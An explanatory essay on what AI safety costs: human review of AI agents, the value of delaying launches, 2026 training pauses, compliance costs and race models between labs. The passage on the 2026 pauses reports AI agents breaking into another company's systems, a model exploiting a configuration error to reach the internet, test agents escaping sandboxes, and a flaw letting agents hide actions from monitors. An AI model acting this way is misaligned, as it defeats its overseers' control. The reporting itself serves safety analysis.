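The experiments cover many ways of working with AI, and few employers add a reviewer mainly to raise the average score. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three aims of human oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. They regard synergy as the most demanding aim, and a reviewer who falls short of it can still prevent a disaster.

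Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments. It gets 100 of them slightly wrong, at $20 each, and sends one payment of $1 million to a fraudster, for a total loss of $1,002,000. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each payment costs $25,000 in wages. The reviewer wrongly changes some good payments, which raises the number of small errors to 300, but has a 50% chance of stopping the fraud. Accuracy falls from 99% to 97%, but the expected loss falls to $506,000, a saving of about 20 times the reviewer's wages.

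An experiment with 2,000 such payments would have only about an 18% chance of including a fraud of this kind, and its results would probably suggest that the reviewer made things worse. The assumed 50% chance that the reviewer stops the fraud may be too high, though, because someone who has just approved thousands of good payments is less alert. The average scores in Vaccaro and colleagues' data can't show whether it is. To find out, an employer could plant a few serious errors among the ordinary payments and count how many the reviewer catches.

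### What one software company did

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a software company that pushed its staff to use AI. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally check before someone merges it. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

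By the end of the period, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90% of them as the work of AI. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
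| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and people reviewed roughly 211 of them and left 99 unreviewed. The number reviewed had more than doubled, while the number left unreviewed had grown about ninefold. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

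The researchers claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, a rough sign of mistakes, stayed about flat. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may mean that much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, but these measures miss security holes, service failures, and code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

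Even a company with a generous AI budget and a strong interest in good code didn't expand human review in line with its output. It gave much of the work to AI reviewers, and towards the end of the study it began approving some changes automatically. The study covers only one company and has no comparison company, so it can't show how much of the change in review was due to AI. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

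### Approving actions, monitoring exceptions and setting limits

Having a person approve every action is the most expensive way to supervise an agent. It can stop a harmful action before it happens, even one nobody predicted, if the reviewer has time to understand the action.

A cheaper option is to let the agent work alone unless something looks wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review this requires. Sixteen agent systems audited patient records, for example to decide whether a patient's kidneys had been injured after a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a review policy determined which verdicts a clinician should check. The study then looked for the cheapest policy that met a reliability target.

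Two of the agents were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% accuracy target, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews in every 1,000 audits. Presumably the second agent's warning signs were better at picking out its wrong answers, which go unreviewed when an agent is confident in them. Chatrath and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells AI services to businesses and so has a commercial interest in the subject. A 76% target also allows nearly a quarter of the audits to be wrong.

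Their method can also cap severe losses, such as the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. The payment agent above shows why a company might want such a cap. It was right 99% of the time, so it would have met almost any target for average reliability, but it lost $1 million on a single payment.

Companies can also set limits in advance. An insurer might block its agent from sending more than $10,000 in a single payment, or from changing a customer's bank details. These limits work however fast the agent acts, and cost little per claim once written. But the insurer loses the legitimate business that the limits block, and is protected only against dangers that someone foresaw. An agent with a $10,000 limit per payment could still send $50,000 in five instalments, unless someone also limited the daily total.

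The table below compares possible costs for the 100-hour project if AI does the other work a hundred times faster. It assumes that monitoring sends 30% of the work to a reviewer, and that the limits take 10 hours to write and can be used for 100 similar projects.

| Form of supervision | Human hours per project | Total hours | Compared with none | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving everything | 10 | 10.9 | 12.1 times | Reviewers run out of time |
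| Monitoring for exceptions | 3 | 3.9 | 4.3 times | Some errors raise no alarm |
| Limits set in advance | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 times | Nobody foresaw the danger |

Monitoring only delays the problem. If the AI became another ten times faster, the monitored project would take 34 times as long as the unsupervised one. Limits on the agent scale better, although someone has to revise them as its abilities and the company's business change.

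Catalini and colleagues propose limiting the total amount of work AI does. A company would set the limit by dividing the amount of harm it will accept by the share of tasks that cause harm. If it will accept 30 harmful errors a day, 60% of the work goes unchecked, and 10% of unchecked work causes harm, then 6% of all tasks cause harm and the AI may do 500 tasks a day. Halving the unchecked share would allow 1,000. But the company needs to know the error rate in work that nobody has checked, so it would still have to pay people to review a random sample.

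A sensible insurer would probably use a mixture. It could block the most dangerous actions outright, have a person approve large payments, and let the agent settle small claims alone while someone checks a sample. Gaube and colleagues also recommend what they call systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many decisions and change the system if necessary. A reviewer who sees one claim at a time won't notice that the agent refuses slightly more claims from one neighbourhood than from another.

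### When review is only nominal

Suppose a reviewer approves 480 claims in an eight-hour day, or one a minute. If the AI agent processing the claims becomes ten times faster and the company hires no more reviewers, the reviewer has six seconds per claim. The company pays the same salary and can still tell customers that a person approves every decision, but the reviewer has too little time to find many errors.

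Reviewers need more than time. Gaube and colleagues write that they also need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to do something about it. An organisation that makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no power to prevent it creates an illusion of control. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but a company could assign someone to that role and still get very little protection from it.

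Habit can weaken review even when the reviewer has the time and authority to do it properly. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion piece about government agencies, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people whose AI tools gave direct answers relied on them more over time and then missed even obvious errors. Productivity targets make this worse, because an official who questions the system falls behind colleagues who don't. Looking things up doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes either. In experiments with GPT-4, a model from 2023, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation bias* that people who researched its answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

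An outside observer can't easily tell nominal review from real review. At He and colleagues' software company, an engineer who approved code without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to add, or may never have opened it. A low rejection rate is just as ambiguous, since it could result from a very good agent or a very tired reviewer.

Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and making sure they can overrule it in practice. An insurer could plant false claims, record how many its reviewers catch, and give them more time if they miss too many. These steps make review more expensive, and an insurer that won't pay for them may get more protection from a firm limit on payments than from a reviewer who approves a claim every six seconds.

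## What delay, audits and safety budgets cost

Human review and payment limits add a cost to each task an AI system does. Other safety costs fall on a whole company or, when safety work causes delay, on everyone waiting for what AI might achieve. Moving engineers and computing power to safety leaves less of both for improving the product. Complying with rules takes lawyers, documents and audits. These costs can overlap. If a company releases a model a month late because its engineers were busy with security, adding the value of the product work they missed to the cost of the delay counts part of the loss twice.

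### A break-even rule for delay

Suppose a successful launch of a powerful AI system is worth 1, a catastrophe leaves 0, and P is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today. Launching today is then worth 1 − P on average. Waiting costs a share d of the future's value but lowers the chance of catastrophe by r, so waiting is worth (1 − d)(1 − P + r). It beats launching today when

(1 − d)(1 − P + r) > 1 − P

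which rearranges to

r > d(1 − P) / (1 − d)

If waiting reduces the future's value by 2% and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than about 1.8 percentage points, to below about 8.2%.

| Chance of catastrophe today | Reduction needed if waiting costs 2% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 points, more than the whole risk |
| 5% | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 1.8 points |
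| 50% | 1.0 point |

The threshold falls as the risk rises, because waiting sacrifices less expected value when a launch is more likely to fail. If P is smaller than d, waiting isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk completely. Two people who put the risk at 1% and 10% can therefore accept the same rule but disagree about whether a particular pause is justified.

The rule assumes that a catastrophe destroys all of the future's value. If it destroyed only half, the threshold in the 10% example would roughly double, to 3.9 points. The rule also assumes that waiting delays the technology, but it may not if rivals carry on.

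### What a year of waiting costs

One argument for speed is that people will die during any delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by speeding up medicine. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have an operation that may kill them, when they will certainly die without it. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play roulette is safe.

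In his simplest calculation, people now alive would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If P is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching immediately raises average life expectancy when (1 − P) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any P below 97%. This cutoff depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If successful AI added only 20 years to the original 40, the cutoff would be 33%.

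The calculation also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. By the same arithmetic, it would be right to kill 97% of people today if the other 3% then lived for 1,400 years, and almost nobody would agree to that. Some readers reject the whole case, including Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead* finds Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he regards AI as a threat to his chances of reaching 65.

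Bostrom's figures are more useful for estimating d. If a successful launch gives every survivor the same very long life, the main loss from waiting a year is the lives of those who die during it. His timing models assume a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The constant rate matches average life expectancy but overstates deaths during a short wait about threefold. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, a one-year delay has to lower the risk by 2.3 percentage points to break even at the constant rate, but by only 0.7 points at the actual rate. The difference shrinks over several decades as people who are now young grow old.

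Averages also hide a conflict between the interests of old and young people. An 85-year-old may not live to see a later launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for the odds to improve. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose from an early launch, so a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. But less general AI might produce effective anti-ageing treatments first. Fewer people would then die waiting for superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would be later. For the same reason, d should be smaller for a pause that covers only the most dangerous models and leaves medical AI alone.

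Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. In the version he posted to a discussion forum, he stresses that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. For someone who gives equal weight to people who will live thousands of years from now, even a very small reduction in the chance of extinction can justify a year's delay, because a year is a tiny share of the future.

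### How much risk the benefits could justify

Economists have also asked how large a risk would be worth running for growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in an economics journal in 2024, Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year people use it, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Official American figures value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. The expected loss from using the AI for one more year is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so using it is worthwhile. As people get richer, though, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times consumption.

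How soon that happens depends on how much people value additional wealth. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility), the value of life rises slowly, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling, as in much of economics, they should stop sooner. In one standard version, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% against a gain of 10%, and they should never switch it on. Jones describes the two danger levels as "completely made up" and uses them only to show how sensitive the answer is.

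His second model has a single risk at launch and allows for the possibility that AI makes people live longer. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. The number γ measures how quickly additional income loses its value, and γ close to 1 is nearly the logarithmic case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
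|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If well-being has an upper limit, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only a few percent. Halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, justifies a much higher risk. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that the strongest reason to accept risk is medical. Much of the gap between Jones's 29% and Bostrom's 97% arises because Bostrom assumes longer lifespans and, in his simplest model, gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as a year today.

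Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk in Jones's model. With γ = 2 and unlimited consumption, putting more weight on later years lowers it from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. Longer lives mean more people are alive at any time, and each additional person counts as a gain in the model. A reader who cares about existing people living well, but not about there being more people, has little reason to accept the 91%. Jones also says that many people feel extinction is worse than the same number of deaths spread over time, which would lower the acceptable risk in every case.

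These cutoffs compare using the AI with never using it, so a risk below the cutoff doesn't mean that people should launch today. Suppose γ is 2, AI would halve the death rate and the risk is 20%. Launching is better than never using AI, because 20% is below the 29% cutoff. But if waiting a year would reduce the value of launching by 2% and lower the risk by more than 1.6 points, waiting is better than launching now. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his pause results, and the corrected version recommends pausing in some cases.

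### What waiting could buy

The reduction in risk, r, is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. Waiting could reduce risk by giving engineers time to fix the system. Even if they don't change it, waiting could give people time to learn whether it is dangerous and avoid using it in the wrong places.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023; journal version 2024) models the benefit of learning whether a new technology is harmful. Each part of the economy can switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may prove harmful, and half of those that switch will be unable to switch back. In the paper's example, people initially think there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, so each year without one is mild evidence of safety. Their estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster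 and about 3% after 40.

The best policy in this example is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then extend it slowly to the rest. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. In the 2.6% case, the paper's formula implies that only about 3% of sectors should have adopted the technology after 20 years.

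A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The first is an assumption that the damage grows with the technology's power. The second is that fast growth makes the distant future very valuable compared with the next few years. At 3.8% growth and a 4% discount rate, the new technology's output 50 years from now still counts for about 90% as much as its output today, so a short delay costs very little and d in the break-even rule is close to zero.

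Acemoglu and Lensman's results depend heavily on their assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. That may hold for dangers that researchers can find in a laboratory. But if people discover most harms through use, they learn much less from a long wait, and a small trial would be better than abstaining, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge. They also find that temporarily holding back only the most dangerous sectors can be better than having no policy. This limited restriction would keep most of the technology's benefits.

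Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a highly capable system exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then a long period of diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

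The longest pauses are warranted when safety improves at a moderate rate. If the danger falls very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting helps little. In one version of the model, safety tests decide the launch date, so a system that keeps passing launches early and one that keeps failing is held back. Such tests are only worth paying for if the people in charge will act on a bad result.

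Bostrom's wait of a few months and Acemoglu and Lensman's of 40 years differ mostly because of their assumptions about what is lost by waiting and how fast waiting helps. Bostrom counts deaths and expects a burst of safety progress, while Acemoglu and Lensman count lost output and assume that people learn slowly. Neither paper has measurements for its rate of learning or repair. Bostrom's plan also requires a developer, or someone with power over it, to stop when the system is most valuable.

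A badly designed pause can make r negative. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen, though he gives no probabilities for them. Work might move to secret or military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early could exhaust public patience before the dangerous period, and one meant to be brief could become permanent. Several of these risks depend on how the pause is designed. For example, a pause with an end date and a list of tests to pass is less likely to become permanent than one with neither.

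### What the pauses of 2026 consumed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early evidence also suggested that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other jobs involving Astra were on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

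OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the model activity being monitored, though it says this varies a lot between jobs. That is close to the 23.7% that Anthropic's early safety filters added to the cost of running a model. OpenAI's figure applies only to monitored activity, so if that made up 30% of a company's computing, monitoring would add 6% to the total.

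A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then closed those routes.

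The two pauses total 25 days, or about 7% of a year. That is an upper limit on the time lost to them, and probably well above the true figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the first pause. Chips that would have trained the largest model could run other work. But the 25 days exclude the large run that stayed on hold and the weeks engineers spent rebuilding systems.

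If a year's delay loses 2% of the future's value, the 11-day pause in September would lose about 0.06%. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, the pause would have to lower that chance by about 0.05 percentage points, or one in 1,850, to meet the break-even rule. This assumes that 11 days at one company delay the whole future by 11 days, which overstates the loss. The benefit is harder to estimate. Closing a route to the internet that agents had found is a definite improvement, but nobody knows how much it lowers the risk of a catastrophe.

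METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs when they reported in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

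OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The lost sales could easily exceed the cost of either pause, but outsiders can only guess how many customers would have paid more for the new model than for the old one. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments and transferred about 150 engineers to safety and security work. Assuming each engineer costs $1 million a year in pay and overheads, the transfer uses about $150 million of labour a year. The work they would otherwise have done might have been worth much more than their pay, or much less if it had failed.

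### What companies say they spend

Frontier developers don't routinely publish the share of their money, computing power or staff that goes to safety. Even if they did, the shares would be hard to compare, because a company could double its reported share by changing what it counts as safety. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, uses a lot of computing power and reduces danger, but it isn't research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

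The best-known commitment shows why the definition matters. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling superintelligence. Leike, whose division of the alignment tax appears above, co-led the team. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had struggled to get computing power, and press reports that month, based on unnamed sources, said OpenAI had never delivered the promised share.

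Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, safety work would have received a fixed amount of computing power, 20% of the company's 2023 amount. If the company's total then grew tenfold, that fixed amount would be 2% of the new total. To keep safety work in step with the rest of the company, a promise would need to cover a share of current computing power, and someone outside the company would need to check it.

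In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. For a company that spends $9 billion a year on AI research, that would be at least $3 billion. The one-third figure is a judgement about priorities, and the paper doesn't calculate what the last billion dollars of that spending would achieve.

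### Whether more money buys more safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, attempts that calculation for a whole country. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than the $85,000 the economy produces per person in a year. He concludes that spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even when he gives future generations no weight. In his central case, the best share is 15.8%. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's argument that some of the money should come out of the AI race.

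The central case starts with a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. Each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The table applies these assumptions to ten years of spending and values each life saved at $10 million.

| Share of output spent each year | Remaining risk | Cost per person over ten years | Value of the risk removed, per person |
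|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97% | $8,500 | about $3,300 |
| 10% | 0.75% | $85,000 | $25,000 |
| 20% | 0.63% | $170,000 | $37,500 |

Raising spending from 10% to 20% of output doubles the cost but raises the benefit by only half. The 15.8% figure also has a problem, because the cost exceeds the benefit in every row of the table. The March 2025 version of the model seems to treat the cost of ten years of spending as one year's, which makes safety look about ten times cheaper than it should. This doesn't affect the $100,000 figure, because it measures what removing the risk would be worth and doesn't depend on how well the spending works.

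Even with the mistake corrected, safety spending can still be worthwhile. If the starting risk is 5% instead of 1%, the first dollar returns about two dollars' worth of safety. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The case for spending is also stronger if the money works better than he assumes, or if future generations are given any weight. But the case for very large budgets then depends on a high estimate of the risk or of what the money can do, and his figures for what the money can do are assumptions.

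Experience suggests that a safeguard's cost is a poor guide to how well it works. Anthropic's newer filters stop more attacks than its older ones while using a small fraction of the computing power. A company that reported only its spending on filters would have seemed to care less about safety after such an improvement. Returns also don't always diminish smoothly. If a restricted system has ten ways out and agents can find all of them, closing nine may achieve little until engineers close the tenth.

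A sudden increase in safety spending could also run into a shortage of researchers. A developer can buy more chips for monitoring within months, but only so many researchers know how to test a model for deception. If every company tries to hire them at once, much of the new money will go into higher pay. A budget that grows steadily and is tied to results, such as the number of planted failures caught or escape routes closed, would probably achieve more than the same total spent in a rush.

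### What compliance costs

The European Commission estimated the costs of the EU's AI Act in an impact assessment published with its proposal for the Act in 2021. The estimates are for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for choosing job applicants. For a typical system costing €170,000, the Commission expected the supplier to pay about €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have compliance verified, together roughly 5% to 9% of the system's price. The organisation using the system would pay a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year for staff time spent overseeing it.

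At €40 an hour, €8,000 a year pays for 200 hours of the human review described earlier, or less than an hour per working day. An employer whose software screens a few dozen applicants a week could do some useful review in that time. One that screens thousands would have to spend more or accept that its review is mostly nominal.

The Commission had an interest in showing that its proposal was affordable, just as companies that oppose a rule have an interest in high estimates. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models after the Commission produced its figures, so the figures are of little use for estimating what the law costs a frontier developer. They are also forecasts, and a survey of what companies paid over their first few years of compliance would be much better evidence.

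There is less information about what American state laws cost. The fiscal analyses that accompany state bills generally estimate the cost to the state government, such as the pay of the officials who enforce the law, but not what developers will spend on lawyers, documents and outside auditors. When a company claims that a state safety law will ruin it and a legislator replies that it will cost almost nothing, there may be no official estimate to check either claim against.

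Companies' costs also differ widely from the average. A quality management system is the set of procedures a company uses to control how it designs and checks its products. A study for the Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies and two consultancies estimated that a supplier without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A start-up that sells a single €170,000 system would pay more for the procedures than it earns from the sale. A large company selling a hundred such systems would pay at most €3,300 per system to set the procedures up, and many large companies already have them.

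## How competition raises the price of caution

A developer that pays for audits or human reviewers, or delays a launch, may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't. So although Christiano thought a whole society could probably handle the 10% gap, it may be too much for one company, as Leike feared. A small invented game shows why.

### Two firms and one market

Two AI developers, firms A and B, compete for a market worth $100 billion. If they work at the same speed, each gets half. If only one hurries, it gets $80 billion and the careful firm gets $20 billion. Each firm that hurries adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table gives expected earnings in billions of dollars, with firm A's first.

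| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| A hurries | 72, 18 | 40, 40 |

A earns more by hurrying, whether B is careful ($72 billion instead of $50 billion) or hurries too ($40 billion instead of $18 billion). B faces the same choice, so both hurry and earn $40 billion each, although each would earn $50 billion if both were careful. When B hurries, being careful alone costs A $22 billion. But a common rule, one that limits all competing developers at once, would make each firm $10 billion better off.

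Hurrying is profitable for two reasons. First, if A hurries while B is careful, A takes $30 billion of the market from B. Second, A bears only part of the danger it adds. Hurrying creates a 10% chance of disaster, which lowers A's expected earnings by $8 billion and B's by $2 billion. A leaves B's loss and the harm to everyone else out of its decision because they fall on others. This part of the added danger is called a hazard externality.

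A large enough risk would make both firms careful, but in this game hurrying stops being the better choice only when each hurrying firm adds 37.5 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Just below that level, both still hurry, and together they make a disaster almost 75% likely.

### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up in a race to build AI. Each of n teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

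Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. Teams stop changing their choices when the gain equals the loss:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

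The chance of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if the formula gives a safety level of 1 or more. With μ = 1 and e = 1, that chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

Information makes the race more dangerous. If each of the two bitter rivals learns its own skill level, or both teams' levels, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. A team that discovers it has little skill can compensate by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Adding more teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, adding teams makes a team weak enough to gamble less likely to win.

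### What delay costs one lab and what it costs all of them

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the timescale of the race. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, a lab devotes 50% to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers.

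Each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does. Research speed rises only with the square root of the computing power used, so halving the research share to 25% stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to only 22. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A year of it at the 5% share removes about 64% of the danger at each later stage. Delay gives this knowledge time to accumulate, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of delay outweighs this added risk.

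A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Without a catastrophe, each lab keeps a basic value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three times that amount. A lab that arrives a year before both rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

Suppose one lab considers finishing a month later. The delay costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money arrives later, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning get worse. All three labs share the safety benefit equally, so the total benefit has to be three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before the lab will accept the delay. If a common rule makes every lab finish a month later, nobody's odds change and the benefit to all three counts. The total benefit then needs to be only 0.25%, a thirty-third as much.

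| How the labs decide | Benefit needed to accept a month's delay | Share spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each races for the prize | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each races but counts the danger it adds for rivals | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
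| A common rule sets one share for all | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months is calculated from Gan's formula.) Removing only the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing only the hazard externality, the danger each lab ignores because it falls on others, closes 61%. These add up to more than 100% because each force strengthens the other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger slows down only if the danger is three times as large as it would otherwise need to be, and slowing down mainly means giving up ground in the contest. Averaged over the two orders in which the forces can be removed, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap.

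A 0.06% research share is nearly a halt. The labs still finish because computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. By then, 0.06% of it is more than three times what a racing lab used for research at the start. If the rule can delay the labs by at most 12 months, the best share is 7.7%, and the risk falls only to 47%. Both rules maximise the labs' own expected payoffs. They don't count the harm a catastrophe would do to other people or the benefit to customers of getting better AI sooner, so the public might prefer a slower or faster pace.

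### More safety research, or one careful lab

Requiring more safety research reduces risk much less than a common rule on speed. In the model, if every lab has to use 25% of its computing power for safety, the risk under racing falls from 75% to 53.6%. If the labs also coordinate their pace, the risk is 4.1%. Racing labs offset part of the improvement by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which leaves none for customers. A real company with billions of dollars in sales wouldn't do that. The model probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up, because it leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs.

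Gan also asks what happens if one lab slows down alone.

| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab is careful | Risk if all use the careful lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one lab shows restraint alone, it reduces risk by only 27% to 30% as much as a common rule would at the same share. The reduction is still useful. At the 0.06% share, risk falls by 18 points, about 14 because the careful lab no longer adds much danger and 4 because its rivals slow down. If the prize were smaller, modest restraint by one lab would make its rivals speed up instead.

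Only the careful lab gives anything up for the 18 points. It finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. By Gan's payoff formula, its expected payoff drops by about a fifth even though the world has become safer, while each rival's more than doubles. Under the common rule, each lab's expected payoff more than triples. A lab could therefore strongly favor the rule and still refuse to go first.

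In the model, labs put more of their computing power into capability research when they have more competitors. Two labs devote 11% to it and run a 53% risk, while four or five devote the maximum of 95% and run an 81% risk. Apart from a common rule, the labs slow to the coordinated pace only if they all publish every capability finding immediately, so that none can get ahead. Real labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign competitors can read whatever they publish.

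### How far to trust the numbers

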